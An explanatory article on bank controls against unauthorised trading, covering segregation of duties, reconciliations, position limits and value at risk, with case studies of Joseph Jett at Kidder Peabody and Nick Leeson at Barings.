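# Internal controls in banks against rogue trading and their repeated failure

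## How a bank checks its own traders

Rogue trading, or more neutrally unauthorised trading, is when a bank employee takes market positions without authority and hides them from the employer. The label "rogue trader" is disputed because in several cases managers had warnings and let the trading go on. The losses can be very large. Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in 1995 after it had put one man in charge of both trading and settlement. Jérôme Kerviel lost Société Générale EUR 4.9 billion in 2008, according to *Mission Green* (2008), the summary report by the bank's own inspectors. Kweku Adoboli lost UBS $2.3 billion in 2011, according to the *Final Notice* (2012) in which Britain's Financial Services Authority fined the Swiss bank.

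All these banks had controls against rogue trading. The controls are based on the principle that whoever takes a risk should not also keep the only record of it, so banks split the work. The front office makes the trades and earns the revenue. The back office confirms, settles and records them. The middle office supports and checks the traders day by day. At Société Générale, a middle-office agent helped traders with daily administration, such as recording trades, and also made the first checks on the size of their earnings and positions. These duties conflict, because someone who spends the day sorting out a trader's paperwork is badly placed to doubt it. A fourth group, product control, is part of the finance department and verifies the profit or loss that each desk reports.

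Segregation of duties is the rule that no one person may both make a trade and confirm, settle or record it. The Basel Committee, through which bank supervisors agree common standards, warns in its guidelines chapter *Operational risk* (2026) that giving one person or team conflicting duties may lead to the concealment of losses. It allows an exception where the bank has dual controls, which require two people to act together, or some other countermeasure. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors wrote in a 2009 draft that banks should "guarantee" segregation of duties, but changed the word to "provide for" after commenters objected that nobody can guarantee it. The committee records the change in its *Feedback statement on the consultation paper on the management of operational risks* (2010).

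### The life of a futures trade

A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. With futures on a share index, the two sides usually pay each other the difference in cash as the index moves, rather than exchanging shares. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 futures on an index at 10,000 points, and each contract is worth EUR 10 a point. Each contract then represents EUR 100,000 of shares, and the whole purchase represents EUR 100 million.

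The trader sends the order to the exchange, often through a broker, and the exchange matches it with sellers the trader never meets. This creates a record of the purchase outside the bank. A clearing house stands between buyer and seller and takes on the risk that one of them fails to pay. The bank usually reaches the clearing house through a clearing firm, which keeps an account of the bank's contracts.

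The trader or a middle-office assistant then books the trade by entering it in the front-office computer system, recording what was traded, how much, at what price, with whom and for which account. Almost every figure the bank later produces about the desk, including its position, risk and daily profit, starts from this entry, so an error here can carry into those figures. The US Federal Reserve's *Overview of Risk Management in Trading Activities*, a 1998 chapter in its manual for bank examiners, therefore calls for reconciliations to ensure that positions reach the risk systems intact.

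A reconciliation compares two records of the same trades, positions or cash. Bank staff call a mismatch a break, which the FSA defines as an item that does not reconcile between two systems or two counterparties. The most useful comparison at this stage is with a confirmation, a message in which the other party to a trade agrees its terms. In a private deal between two banks, the other bank sends the confirmation. For futures, the clearing firm's daily statement serves the same purpose. The back office should receive these messages directly, because a confirmation that passes through the trader is much weaker evidence.

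Most breaks have ordinary causes, such as a mistyped price or a trade made at four o'clock but booked at six. When staff cannot explain an item at once, they may hold the amount in a suspense account until they can. An error account, used for mistaken trades, is one kind. These accounts are risky because they take an item out of the ordinary reports before anyone has explained it. CEBS added the analysis of these accounts to its draft after commenters pointed out the omission. The draft already called for senior managers to be told of any suspicious activity in the accounts and to act on it.

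The clearing house then requires a deposit against future losses, called the initial margin. If that were 8%, the bank would have to put up EUR 8 million for the 1,000 contracts, in cash or securities. (Société Générale paid most of its deposits in bonds and made up any shortfall in cash.) The clearing house also settles gains and losses every day. If the index closes 100 points lower, at 9,900, the 1,000 contracts lose EUR 1 million at EUR 10 a point each, and the back office must pay that sum in cash to meet what is known as a margin call. Before paying, the back office compares the amount the clearing firm claims with the amount calculated from the bank's own accounts, a check that works only if the bank has booked the trade correctly.

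Settlement, the final exchange of money or securities, involves little money for an index future because daily payments have already covered nearly all of the gain or loss. When the trader sells the contracts or they expire, the back office pays or receives the final day's difference and checks that the contracts no longer appear on its own books or the clearing firm's.

Each evening the front-office system also values the position at the closing price, which in the example gives a loss of EUR 1 million. Product control then has to understand and validate that figure and the positions behind it. It does this partly by profit attribution, which splits the reported profit into the market moves, positions and fees that should have produced it. If a desk holds 1,000 contracts on a day when the index falls 1%, it should lose about EUR 1 million from the market move. If it reports a profit of EUR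 3 million instead, product control has to explain the EUR 4 million difference.

Traders can have a say in how their own reported profits are checked. Product controllers can suspend or adjust a reported profit to allow for booking errors, timing differences and late prices. At UBS, the FSA found that the trader typically requested these suspensions and adjustments. At Société Générale, the front office had to approve each day's earnings within two days and comment on any amount above EUR 500,000, but the manager could delegate the approval to the trader who had made the trades.

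### Position limits and value at risk

A position limit is the largest position a trader or desk may hold. UBS's exchange-traded funds desk had a limit of $50 million overnight and $100 million during the day, and Kerviel's desk had a limit of EUR 125 million. Both desks' limits applied to the net position, which is purchases minus sales, rather than the gross position, which is purchases plus sales. A trader who has bought 600 contracts and sold 400 has a net position of 200 and a gross position of 1,000.

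Banks have good reason to watch a dealer's net position. A dealer who buys from some customers and sells to others all day builds up a very large gross position, but most of it cancels out, and only the remainder gains or loses with the market. The Federal Reserve points out that hedging this remainder is also much cheaper than hedging every trade. A tight limit on the gross position would stop the dealer from doing the job.

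The Federal Reserve's chapter states that limits need not be absolute, but that control staff fully independent of the traders should monitor them. A trader who wants to exceed a limit should first get at least oral approval from a senior manager outside the trading area, with written approval on file. Senior managers should also deal with repeated excesses.

EUR 50 million of government bonds is a much safer holding than EUR 50 million of shares in a small company, so banks also limit risk by a measure that takes account of how much prices move. Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that a position should exceed only on a stated small share of days, such as 1 in 100. In its simplest form:

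VaR = V × σ × z × √h

Here V is the value of the position, σ (sigma) is its daily volatility (the standard deviation of its daily percentage change), h is the number of days, and z is a number that depends on the confidence level. If price changes follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and average zero, z is about 2.33 at 99% confidence, because a normal variable falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its average about 1% of the time. For a position of EUR 100 million with a daily volatility of 1%, the one-day 99% VaR is 100 million × 0.01 × 2.33, or about EUR 2.33 million. The bank should expect to lose more than that on two or three trading days a year. The formula does not show how much more, and extreme days are more common in real markets than under a normal distribution.

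Risk managers know these statistical weaknesses well. A more important weakness for unauthorised trading is that V comes from the bank's own records, so the formula measures only the risk of booked positions. Traders at Allfirst and National Australia Bank, whose losses came to light in 2002 and 2004, found ways around limits of this kind.

### How a false sale hides a real purchase

The trader might instead make the same purchase of 1,000 contracts without authority. The purchase would breach the desk's limit within minutes of booking, so the trader also enters a fictitious sale of 1,000 contracts at the same price. A fictitious trade is an entry in the bank's systems for a trade that no outside party made. The table compares the records with and without the fictitious sale, after the index has fallen 1%.

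| Record | Real purchase only | With the false sale |
|---|---|---|
| Net position in the front-office system | 1,000 contracts | 0 |
| Gross position in the front-office system | 1,000 contracts | 2,000 contracts |
| One-day 99% VaR (before the fall) | EUR 2.33 million | 0 |
| Profit or loss in the front-office system | loss of EUR 1 million | 0 |
| Position on the clearing firm's statement | 1,000 contracts | 1,000 contracts |
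| Cash the bank must pay the clearing firm | EUR 1 million | EUR 1 million |

Every figure a desk manager normally checks has fallen to zero. The gross position has doubled, but 2,000 contracts may look like an ordinary day's business on a busy desk. The last two rows are unchanged because the trader cannot alter them.

Where the break appears depends on which systems the false entry reaches. If it stays in the front-office system, the front office shows a position of zero while the back office, which has only the real trade, shows 1,000 contracts. Comparing those two systems will reveal the difference, but comparing the back office's records with the clearing firm's will not, since both show only the real trade. If the false sale reaches the back office's books as a futures trade, the clearing firm's statement will contradict it the next morning.

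The trader can avoid the clearing firm by entering the false sale as a private deal. No outside statement then contradicts the sale, but the expected confirmation never arrives, and it can be a long time before anyone notices. Société Générale's inspectors explain that, by market practice, trades with a deferred start are confirmed only a few days before that start, and that the bank did not confirm trades between its own companies at all but reconciled them once a month. The trader can keep the net position at zero by cancelling the false sale before the check is due and entering a new one. However, the trader must keep repeating this, and each cancellation leaves a trace that anyone reviewing cancellations can find.

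Records kept by outsiders are the hardest to falsify. The trader has no password to the clearing firm's system, and the clearing firm, which has its own money at stake, has no reason to make the bank's position look better than it is. The firm's records also come with demands for cash. A bank can carry a wrong number in its accounts for months, but it must pay margin calls when they fall due. A rising market creates the opposite problem for the trader, because the bank receives cash that no reported profit explains.

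An accurate outside record helps only if someone at the bank examines it. The back office at Société Générale made a single daily payment to each clearing firm, covering all the bank's traders there. Its procedures required staff to check that the amount claimed matched the bank's accounts, but not to judge whether the amount was sensible or identify whose trades had caused it, although the clearing firm supplied a breakdown by account every day. A reconciliation only finds differences between two records, so it will miss a huge unauthorised position that both show correctly.

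Some banks and regulators have responded by looking at gross figures as well as net ones. In January 2008 Société Générale updated its trading handbook to make desk managers responsible for checking net and gross positions daily, but it had not circulated the new version when the fraud came to light that month. The final European guidelines of October 2010 required banks to limit the value each trader can buy and sell, according to MLex's *Committee of European Banking Supervisors Statement* (2010), a summary by a regulatory news service. A false sale counts towards this kind of limit, whereas it would free up room under a net limit.

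### Three lines of defence

Banks arrange these checks in three lines of defence. According to the FSA, the first line at UBS consisted of front-office supervisors and the operations staff who verified and settled trades. The second was the finance, risk and compliance departments, with product control part of finance. The third was internal audit, which reported directly to the chairman of the board and to the risk committee.

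Rulebooks draw the boundaries between the lines of defence differently. The Basel Committee makes the business unit the first line, an independent operational risk department the second and independent assurance the third. Its definition of a business unit includes finance and operations, so product control would count as part of the first line. I suspect this classification makes little difference to traders. A controller's independence depends on who the controller reports to and what earns them a bonus.

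The Federal Reserve wants risk managers to have reporting lines fully independent of the trading groups, and it asks examiners to check that risk managers' pay gives them no reason to be lenient with traders.

The Basel Committee expects the second line of defence to form its own view of the main risks and controls, challenge the business unit's view, and keep evidence that it did so. In practice, the second line relies largely on what the first line reports. If operations staff accept a trader's explanation for a break (a mismatch between trade records) and close it, product control may never learn of it, as happened at UBS.

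Internal auditors periodically test whether the other checks work. The Federal Reserve wants them to recalculate the risk figures in management reports from the underlying positions, and to test whether traders kept to their limits. If the positions are false, recalculating will produce the same false figures, so auditors also need to check a sample of trades against outside records.

A few of the controls on the Basel Committee's list do not depend on matching records. One is a policy that keeps employees away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks, while someone else has to manage their positions. Another is a search for businesses whose returns are out of line with reasonable expectations. The committee gives the example of a supposedly low-risk, low-margin trading activity that earns unusually high returns, which may point to a breach of controls.

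### Unauthorised trades and bad bets

A bank can lose just as much on trades it approved as on unauthorised ones. JPMorgan's "London Whale" loss of 2012, more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, was mainly on approved trades. The positions were in the bank's books and managers knew of the strategy, though it was disputed whether staff had understated the losses. Supervisors class losses from approved positions as market risk and unauthorised trading as operational risk, which the Basel Committee defines as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events.

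Managing market positions and preventing operational failures overlap, because a hidden position loses money only when the market moves against it. CEBS conceded that the two tasks cannot be cleanly separated, since banks use some of the same systems for both. But the remedies differ. Managers have the right numbers for an approved bet and must judge whether the risk is worth taking. Good judgement cannot uncover an unauthorised bet when the numbers are wrong and show a net position of zero, hiding the 1,000 contracts behind it.

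## Kidder Peabody, 1994: profits created by an accounting system

Kidder Peabody, a Wall Street firm owned by General Electric (GE), recorded profits that its bond trader Joseph Jett had not made. Jett joined the firm in July 1991 and began trading US government bonds the following month. By the end of March 1994, his ledger showed a profit of $264 million, although his trading had lost $74.7 million. The $338.7 million difference came from exchanges of securities that could not earn anything, according to *In the Matter of Orlando Joseph Jett* (2004), an opinion of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Kidder's trading system calculated these false profits from the instructions Jett typed in, so he did not have to invent customers or enter false prices.

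### Strips and reconstitution

A US Treasury bond pays interest, usually every six months, and repays its face value at the end. Since 1985 the Treasury has let dealers split a bond into its individual payments, which traders call strips. A new 30-year bond splits into 61 strips, 60 for the interest payments and one for the principal. A strip pays nothing before its due date, so it sells for less than its face value, and its price tends to rise as the date approaches. A dealer who collects the full set can turn it back into the bond, which is called a reconstitution, or recon.

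The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the Fed) makes both kinds of exchange for a small fee. In Jett's time, an exchange took about three hours and the Fed accepted no instructions for a future date, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Orlando Joseph Jett* (1998), the earlier decision by administrative law judge Carol Fox Foelak. The exchange itself makes no profit because the dealer is owed the same payments before and after.

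When the strips cost less than the bond, a dealer can profit by buying the strips, reconstituting them into the bond and selling it. But many firms watch for these gaps, which are small and close quickly. Melvin Mullin, Jett's first supervisor, testified that a trader could not expect to make more than 0.2% this way, or $200,000 on $100 million of bonds. The SEC's expert thought even that figure was too high.

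### How a future date produced a profit

Kidder had designed its system, Government Trader, for real trades. It treated a recon as a sale of strips and a purchase of the bond, and it let the trader choose the settlement date. For a future date, the system gave the strips a forward price, which is a price fixed today for later delivery. A strip's forward price is normally above its current price, because the seller has to wait for the money. In simple form:

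F = S × (1 + r × t)

Here S is today's price, r is the annual interest rate and t is the time in years. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a strip worth 80 today has a three-month forward price of 80 × (1 + 0.05 × 0.25), or 81.

In a real forward sale, the extra 1 pays the seller for holding the strip for three months, and financing costs use up much of it. Kidder's system compared the forward price of 81 with the current price of 80 and immediately booked a profit of 1. The bond side of the exchange did not offset this gain, because the system priced the bond for delivery the next day and a bond's quoted price leaves out accrued interest.

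The gain then disappeared day by day. If interest rates did not change, the strip would be worth about 80.33 after one month, 80.67 after two and 81 on the settlement date, so the remaining profit would fall to 0.67, 0.33 and finally zero. A single recon therefore did little lasting damage to Kidder's accounts.

Government Trader applied this method to the whole set of strips, so the immediate profit was roughly the interest due on the bond up to the settlement date. Jett could increase this profit by choosing a larger exchange, a later settlement date or a bond with a higher interest rate, and he could see the effect of an entry on his profits within 14 seconds. The judge cites a recon of $200 million of a 12% bond, entered 25 weeks ahead. Interest for those 25 weeks comes to about $11.5 million.

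To keep the profits on the books, he had to enter more and more recons. Suppose a trader wants to report a profit of 1 every month, using the three-month recon in the example. One recon is enough in the first month. By the second month it has lost a third of its gain, so the trader needs 1.33 new ones, then 1.78 in the third month and 2.37 in the fourth. Covering any losses on real trades requires still more.

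Until November 1992 the system allowed settlement dates no more than five business days ahead. Kidder then upgraded it to accept any future date, and Jett entered a recon for settlement 203 days ahead that month. New exchanges grew from about $2 billion in December 1991 to $664 billion in March 1994.

Jett could cancel a recon before it settled by entering the opposite exchange for the same bond, amount and date, which traders called pairing off. From September 1993 he and his staff paired off more than nine in ten of the forward exchanges. Many of the exchanges could never have settled. With one 11.75% bond, for example, the recons open at the end of a month required up to 3.8 times as many principal strips as existed.

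The table separates the false profits from the desk's real results, using the SEC's 2004 figures. The figures for the second half of 1993 are the full-year totals minus those for the first half.

| Period | Reported profit ($ million) | False profit from exchanges | Real trading and interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 32.5 | 40.4 | −7.9 |
| January–June 1993 | 66.7 | 58.5 | 8.2 |
| July–December 1993 | 84.0 | 139.7 | −55.7 |
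| Whole period, July 1991 to March 1994 | 264.0 | 338.7 | −74.7 |

Kidder gave Jett bonuses of $5,000 for 1991, $2.1 million for 1992 and $9.3 million for 1993, the year it named him its Man of the Year. It deferred part of the last two bonuses, so he received $8.21 million of them before tax. Edward Cerullo, the head of fixed income and Jett's supervisor from February 1993, received $15.4 million for 1993, partly because of Jett's results.

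### The questions Kidder's staff asked

Several people at Kidder looked into Jett's trading in 1993. Staff on the repo desk, which borrowed cash and securities for the traders and had to find the strips for each recon, complained first. They kept a list of planned exchanges in calendars that lay open on a desk. That spring Jim Rizzi, who ran the list, asked whether Jett's trades existed only on paper. Cerullo's assistant, David Bernstein, who had never worked as a trader, looked into it and told him that the trades and customers were real.

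In May and June Bernstein asked Jett directly whether forward recons affected profit. Jett replied, correctly, that the system made the strips' prices add up to the bond's price plus accrued interest. Bernstein testified that he took this to mean interest up to the day of the trade, rather than up to settlement, and he concluded that forward recons did not affect profit. The SEC judge found that Jett did not lie in these meetings, but knew Bernstein had misunderstood and did not correct him.

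The internal auditors who reviewed the desk that August and September confirmed that Kidder had a process for monitoring profit, but did not check the profit figures. Cerullo worried that Jett might be taking too much risk, so he had the division's risk manager ask Jett where the profits came from. Jett named customer business, price gaps between strips and bonds, and trades on interest rates. The risk manager passed this answer to Cerullo.

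Kidder's position reports did little to expose the false profits. Jett could match a 90-day recon with a seven-day exchange in the opposite direction, which left his net position at zero but kept most of the false profit. No outside record contradicted him either, because Kidder sent the Fed no confirmation until the day before settlement. The Fed also had no grounds to demand cash from Kidder, whereas a clearing firm can demand it when a futures position loses money.

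Kidder hired Gary Lynch, a former SEC enforcement chief, to investigate. He concluded in August 1994 that Jett had acted alone, and he blamed "lax oversight, as well as poor judgments and missed opportunities", according to *KIDDER, PEABODY* (1994), an Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Lynch thought Jett's superiors could have caught the fraud by checking basic details such as trading dates.

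The judge was less sure that closer reading would have helped. A recon could appear as 62 separate entries in the daily trading journal, and Bernstein already knew about the future dates when he reached the wrong conclusion. I find her view more convincing because, although the dates were a warning, someone still had to ask how the system turned them into profit.

Lynch was working for the firm he was investigating, and not everyone accepted that one trader and careless supervisors fully explained what happened. Pare (1994), in *JACK WELCH'S NIGHTMARE ON WALL STREET*, argued that Kidder's problems existed long before Jett arrived.

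### How the scheme came to light

In early 1994 Cerullo again became concerned about the risks behind Jett's profits and asked Bernstein to investigate. Bernstein noticed that the profits had risen with the volume of exchanges that Jett was pairing off and replacing with later ones. He worked out that a forward recon automatically produced a profit, and by the end of March he had counted more than $300 million of these profits. When Kidder cancelled the open exchanges, its ledger showed a loss of over $300 million.

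Kidder fired Jett on 17 April 1994, and GE took a charge of $350 million before tax. The SEC's estimate of the false profit is slightly lower because its staff used a different method that counted even next-day exchanges as forward trades. The brokerage PaineWebber bought most of Kidder's business, and by early 1995 Kidder no longer existed.

### Jett's defence and the rulings

Jett argued that he had used the system openly and that his superiors knew. Some evidence supported this. The red calendars were available to anyone on the repo desk, and he gave the auditors full access to his desk and traders. From September 1993 Kidder was also trying to reduce its assets while it sought bank credit, and Cerullo's plan included using forward trades to move strips off the balance sheet. Jett said that Bernstein had told him to keep postponing the exchanges, and that he entered recons to recover the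 losses this caused. But the plan cannot explain the earlier false profits, which had reached about $17 million by October 1992.

Jett also claimed that the profits were real but recorded early, because he bought the strips needed for the recons and would earn the interest on them. The SEC's expert, Richard Klotz, replied that the cost of financing the strips and hedging them with futures would have used up nearly all of that income. Jett also had not bought all the strips he needed.

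Judge Foelak decided in July 1998 that Jett had intended to deceive and defraud Kidder, and that its managers had neither approved the scheme nor known about it. But she ruled that he had not broken the securities laws against fraud, which require a connection with the purchase or sale of securities, because the exchanges with the Fed were neither. She found that he had caused, and aided and abetted, violations of the record-keeping rules, because the false profits appeared in Kidder's ledgers and regulatory reports. She barred him from working for a broker or dealer and ordered him to give up the $8.21 million, with interest, and pay a $200,000 penalty.

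In Black Enterprise's *Wall Street Rogues*, Jett later said of the decision that "she also said I didn't commit fraud". This leaves out her finding about his intent.

The commissioners reviewed the evidence again and overturned the judge's ruling on securities fraud in March 2004. They noted that Kidder had bought real strips for some of the exchanges, and that the false profits hid losses on real trades and led the firm to let Jett trade more. They considered it highly implausible that many employees had understood the scheme and let it grow. They kept the judge's penalties but dropped the interest, and a federal court enforced their order in 2007, according to the SEC's *Court Enforces Commission's $8.21 Million Disgorgement Order against Orlando Joseph Jett* (2007).

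Federal prosecutors decided not to charge Jett, so no criminal court ruled on the case. In 1998, an industry arbitration panel voted two to one to reject Kidder's claims for money from him. Jett said the panel had exonerated him, but it also refused to award him his deferred bonuses and made no formal findings. Jett, who is Black, also alleged racial discrimination by Kidder and the SEC. The judge and the commissioners looked for evidence of it and found none.

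The commissioners stressed that their ruling did not clear Jett's managers. Mullin and Cerullo had already settled charges of failing to supervise him, with temporary suspensions and penalties of $25,000 and $50,000.

### Profit attribution as a control

Profit attribution could have exposed the scheme much earlier. Product control can carry it out each day in five steps:

1. Revalue the previous evening's positions at today's closing prices, taken from a source outside the desk.
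2. Add the interest earned on those positions and subtract the cost of financing them.
3. For each new trade, compare the price the other party agreed with the closing price.
4. Add fees received and subtract fees paid.
5. Subtract the total from the reported profit, and investigate any large remainder before accepting the figure.

Suppose a desk holds $400 million of strips, which earn 5% a year and cost 3% to finance. Interest rates fall slightly during the day, and the strips gain 0.1%. The trader also enters a recon of another $800 million of strips for settlement in three months, with the same 80-to-81 pricing as before.

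| Source of the day's profit | $ million |
|---|---|
| Market gain on strips already held | 0.40 |
| Interest earned minus financing cost | 0.02 |
| Profit on customer trades, after fees | 0.08 |
| **Total explained** | **0.50** |
| **Profit reported by the trading system** | **10.50** |
| **Unexplained** | **10.00** |

The result depends on whether product control accepts the trading system's forward price in the third step. If it does, it will record the $10 million as profit on a new trade and have nothing left to explain. If it insists on a price agreed with an outside party, it will find none, because the Fed has not agreed to anything. The old recon will then lose about $110,000 a day even if interest rates do not move, so product control would repeatedly see gains on new entries and losses on old ones.

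A rough comparison with normal profits would also have shown that something was wrong. By Mullin's estimate, a trader could make at most $400,000 from price gaps on $200 million of bonds, while the 25-week recon would have shown a profit of about $11.5 million. Managers can still choose to accept unexplained profits, as they later did at UBS.

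## Barings, 1995: one man in charge of trading and settlement

At Kidder, no outside record contradicted the profits that Joseph Jett reported. Nick Leeson, Barings' head trader in Singapore, dealt on public exchanges that recorded his contracts and demanded cash against them, but he also ran the office that received those records. He hid his losses from 1992 until Barings collapsed on 26 February 1995, when they came to £827 million. Kenneth Clarke, Britain's finance minister, gave Parliament that figure in July 1995 (Hansard, 1995), on the day he published the official inquiry's findings in the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995).

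### How Leeson came to run both offices

Leeson was a junior clerk at Coutts and at Morgan Stanley before he joined Barings, according to Shale in the magazine Euromoney. At Barings he worked in settlements in Singapore, installed the back-office system of Barings Futures Singapore (BFS) and recruited its six floor traders. In 1992 he became BFS's general manager and head trader.

Leeson's double role looked fairly ordinary at first. In 1992 BFS only carried out orders for other Barings companies and their clients, and small brokers in Singapore usually put one person in charge of both offices. The High Court in London found this in a later case against BFS's auditors, according to *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, a summary of the judgment by the barristers at Maitland Chambers. In 1993 BFS also began trading for itself, which gave Leeson trading results of his own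 to protect, and Barings left him in charge of the records.

Nobody clearly supervised Leeson. His two senior managers in Singapore, James Bax and Simon Jones, thought he answered to London, according to the case study *Not Just One Man*. Mary Walz, a derivatives manager in London, thought Fernando Gueler in Tokyo oversaw his daily trading, while Gueler thought she did.

### The trades Barings had authorised

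Barings allowed Leeson to carry out clients' orders and to do one kind of trade for the bank, which it called switching. Futures on the Nikkei 225, a Japanese share index, traded both in Osaka and on the Singapore International Monetary Exchange (SIMEX), sometimes at slightly different prices. Leeson's job was to buy the cheaper contract, sell the more expensive one at the same time, and reverse both trades when the price gap closed. He did similar trades in Japanese interest-rate futures. He had no authority to sell options.

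A SIMEX contract on the Nikkei was worth ¥500 a point, half as much as an Osaka contract. Suppose Leeson bought 1,000 contracts in Osaka at 19,000 points and sold 2,000 in Singapore at 19,010. If the two prices then met, Barings would earn 10 points, or ¥10 million (about $100,000). If the whole market fell 100 points, Barings would lose ¥100 million in Osaka and gain the same amount in Singapore.

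Barings saw so little risk in these matched trades that it set no limit on Leeson's gross position. A matched position needs a deposit at each exchange, but it should not keep absorbing cash after that, because each day the bank receives on one side what it pays on the other.

### How Leeson used account 88888

BFS opened account 88888 in July 1992. BFS's own system listed it as an error account, but SIMEX's listed it as a client account of Barings in London. According to *How Leeson's deceit went unchecked for months* (Gleeson, 1995), a newspaper article based on a confidential report to Barings' administrators, BFS staff also believed the account belonged to London. Leeson used the account for unauthorised bets, for official positions he had failed to match by the end of the day, and for losses he wanted to remove from his official trading.

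Leeson first asked a systems consultant, in early July 1992, to delete account 88888 from the daily reports that BFS sent to London. The account stayed in a separate file of margin data, so London kept receiving information about it until the collapse. In Singapore, Leeson told staff to shred the office copy of the account's statements and give him the customer's copy.

Leeson used cross-trades to move losses into account 88888. In a cross-trade, a member of an exchange matches a buyer and a seller among its own customers. It can do this on the trading floor at the market price after calling out the price three times without finding a taker. Leeson matched 88888 with the accounts that held Barings' official switching positions, then told the settlement staff to change the prices in Contac, BFS's settlement system.

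On 20 January 1995, for example, account 88888 bought 6,984 contracts from the Nikkei switching account at 18,950 points. Contac recorded an average price of 19,019. At ¥500 a point, the extra 69 points moved about ¥240 million of profit to the switching account and left 88888 with an equal loss. The staff split the purchase into several entries at different prices so that it looked like a day's worth of separate trades. Five of these cross-trades between 20 and 26 January moved a net ¥2.2 billion, more than $20 million. Leeson also entered trades between the accounts that had never taken place on the floor.

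The growing deficit in 88888 would have shown up in BFS's accounts at the end of a month or year, so Leeson brought the balance to zero whenever a report was due. In 1992 he did this with real money. London sent BFS a payment that reached its bank on 1 October, and he recorded it in 88888 as received on 30 September. He did the same in December. From February 1993 he mostly used false accounting entries, which he reversed the next day. Gleeson describes the other side of these entries as invented debts owed to BFS, with different debtors at different month ends.

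Leeson also sold options to raise cash. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy at a fixed price, called the strike, and a put option gives the right to sell at it. The seller receives a premium at once and pays out later if the market moves the buyer's way. Over 14 months Leeson sold more than 37,000 pairs of calls and puts with the same strike, known as straddles. The seller's result at expiry, measured in index points, is:

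Profit = P − |N − K|

Here P is the premium for the pair, N is the Nikkei at expiry and K is the strike. With a strike of 19,000 and a premium of 1,000 points, the seller earns 700 points if the Nikkei ends at 19,300 and loses 1,000 if it ends at 17,000. Leeson credited the premiums to account 88888, which reduced its deficit or, as in December 1993, cancelled it. In exchange, Barings took on a liability that could become much larger than the premium.

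He also had to limit the deposits that SIMEX demanded. BFS sent SIMEX a daily report of large positions by client, and a program called SPAN used it to calculate the deposit, known as initial margin. If one client has bought 10,000 contracts and another has sold 10,000, the exchange needs a deposit from both, since either may fail to pay. Leeson's reports set the purchases in 88888 against the sales in the switching account, so SPAN calculated a deposit only on the difference. The Independent reported from his sentencing that false reports led SIMEX to return almost S$115 million (£53 million) that it was entitled to keep. SIMEX's records were therefore less independent of Leeson than they appeared, because the exchange based its deposits on figures from BFS.

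At the end of 1994 Leeson hid the deficit with a false option trade, which left BFS's books showing about ¥7.8 billion ($83 million) due from Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, an American investment firm. When the auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, asked about the debt, they received a falsified confirmation and, later, fabricated evidence that the money had arrived in a BFS account at Citibank.

### The hidden losses

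The table compares the profits Leeson reported with his actual results, using the official inquiry's figures as reproduced in *Not Just One Man*. The 1992 loss is the cumulative loss at the end of 1993 minus the loss for 1993.

| Period | Reported profit (£ million) | Actual result (£ million) | Hidden loss at end of period (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | no figure | about −2 | about 2 |
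| 1993 | 8.8 | −21 | 23 |
| 1994 | 28.5 | −185 | 208 |
| 1995, to the collapse | 18.6 | −619 | 827 |

Sources also give other totals for the loss. The High Court used £791 million. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), the cost of closing the positions raises the official figure to £927 million.

The losses did not grow steadily. After about a year a rising market wiped out a hidden loss of £6 million, and Leeson could have stopped without anyone finding out. Leeson, in *How account 88888 sank Britain's oldest bank*, an extract from his memoir, recalls using the account again first thing the following Monday. (Later researchers have studied whether he was doubling his bets to win back losses.)

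The largest losses came after the Kobe earthquake of 17 January 1995. Leeson's straddles were profitable only if the Nikkei stayed at around 19,000 to 20,000. The index ended that week at 18,950 and fell to 17,950 the following Monday. Account 88888 had held no net position in Nikkei futures before the earthquake. On 20 January Leeson bought 10,814 contracts, perhaps because he expected a recovery or hoped to push the index up himself. By 22 February he held more than 60,000, so each further fall of 1,000 points would cost about ¥30 billion, or roughly $300 million. He had also bet that Japanese government bonds would fall, but they rose.

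Earlier discovery might have saved the bank. At the end of 1994, Barings had a hidden loss of £208 million and recorded capital of about £350 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia concluded that the loss might not have brought Barings down at that point. Eisenhammer (1995), in *Barings was warned twice about disaster two warnings of disaster*, reported evidence that Barings was already technically bankrupt by then, but the loss and capital figures do not support this.

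### How London paid the margin calls

At first, Leeson paid for his positions with clients' money. SIMEX required BFS to collect more margin from its customers than it had to deposit with the exchange, and he used the surplus. By early 1994 this was no longer enough, so he began asking London for dollars without linking the requests to particular customers. Barings companies in London and Tokyo had sent BFS $354 million by the end of 1994, and they sent another $835 million in the next two months. The combined amount was about twice the capital of the whole group.

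BFS sent London data on each client's positions, so London could calculate how much margin the clients needed, but the requests were for more than that. According to Gleeson, London seems to have assumed that the excess paid for positions of Barings' Japanese securities company, although that company got its funding from outside banks and other parts of the group. The amount London could not match to any position grew from £22 million at the end of 1993 to £120 million a year later, and to £306 million by 24 February 1995.

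From November 1994 the requests were usually for round sums, split equally between clients' positions and the bank's own. This was odd, because the clients and the bank were very unlikely to need exactly the same amount of margin on one day, let alone on most days. Tony Hawes, the group treasurer, noticed the pattern but put it down to poor bookkeeping. In February 1995 Tony Railton, a settlement clerk from London, discovered that a BFS clerk started with the total needed for the day and made up the individual figures to match.

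Much of the money appeared in London's books as loans to clients who had not yet paid their margin. Barings seemed to be lending them more than £300 million against collateral of about £31 million. Its credit committee never formally reviewed these loans, and nobody set a limit for each client. BFS had only one outside client of its own, the Tokyo office of Banque Nationale de Paris.

Cash was also flowing in the wrong direction for the Nikkei trades Leeson reported. On 24 February, Barings in London believed he had sold about 30,000 Nikkei contracts in Singapore and bought the equivalent in Osaka. The index had fallen for weeks, so the reported Singapore positions should have brought in daily payments. Barings would still have owed deposits there, but it could have estimated them by running SPAN on those positions.

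### The warnings

The High Court found that Deloitte & Touche, BFS's auditors for 1992 and 1993, had negligently missed two warnings in the accounts for those years. One was the payment that Leeson had backdated from 1 October to 30 September. The other was that in 1993 SIMEX owed BFS more margin than BFS held for its customers. BFS should have held more than SIMEX owed it, so it must have been paying margin on positions of its own. The judge held, though, that by the end of April 1994 Barings' own failings had become the cause of the losses, since London was sending Leeson money without finding out why he needed it.

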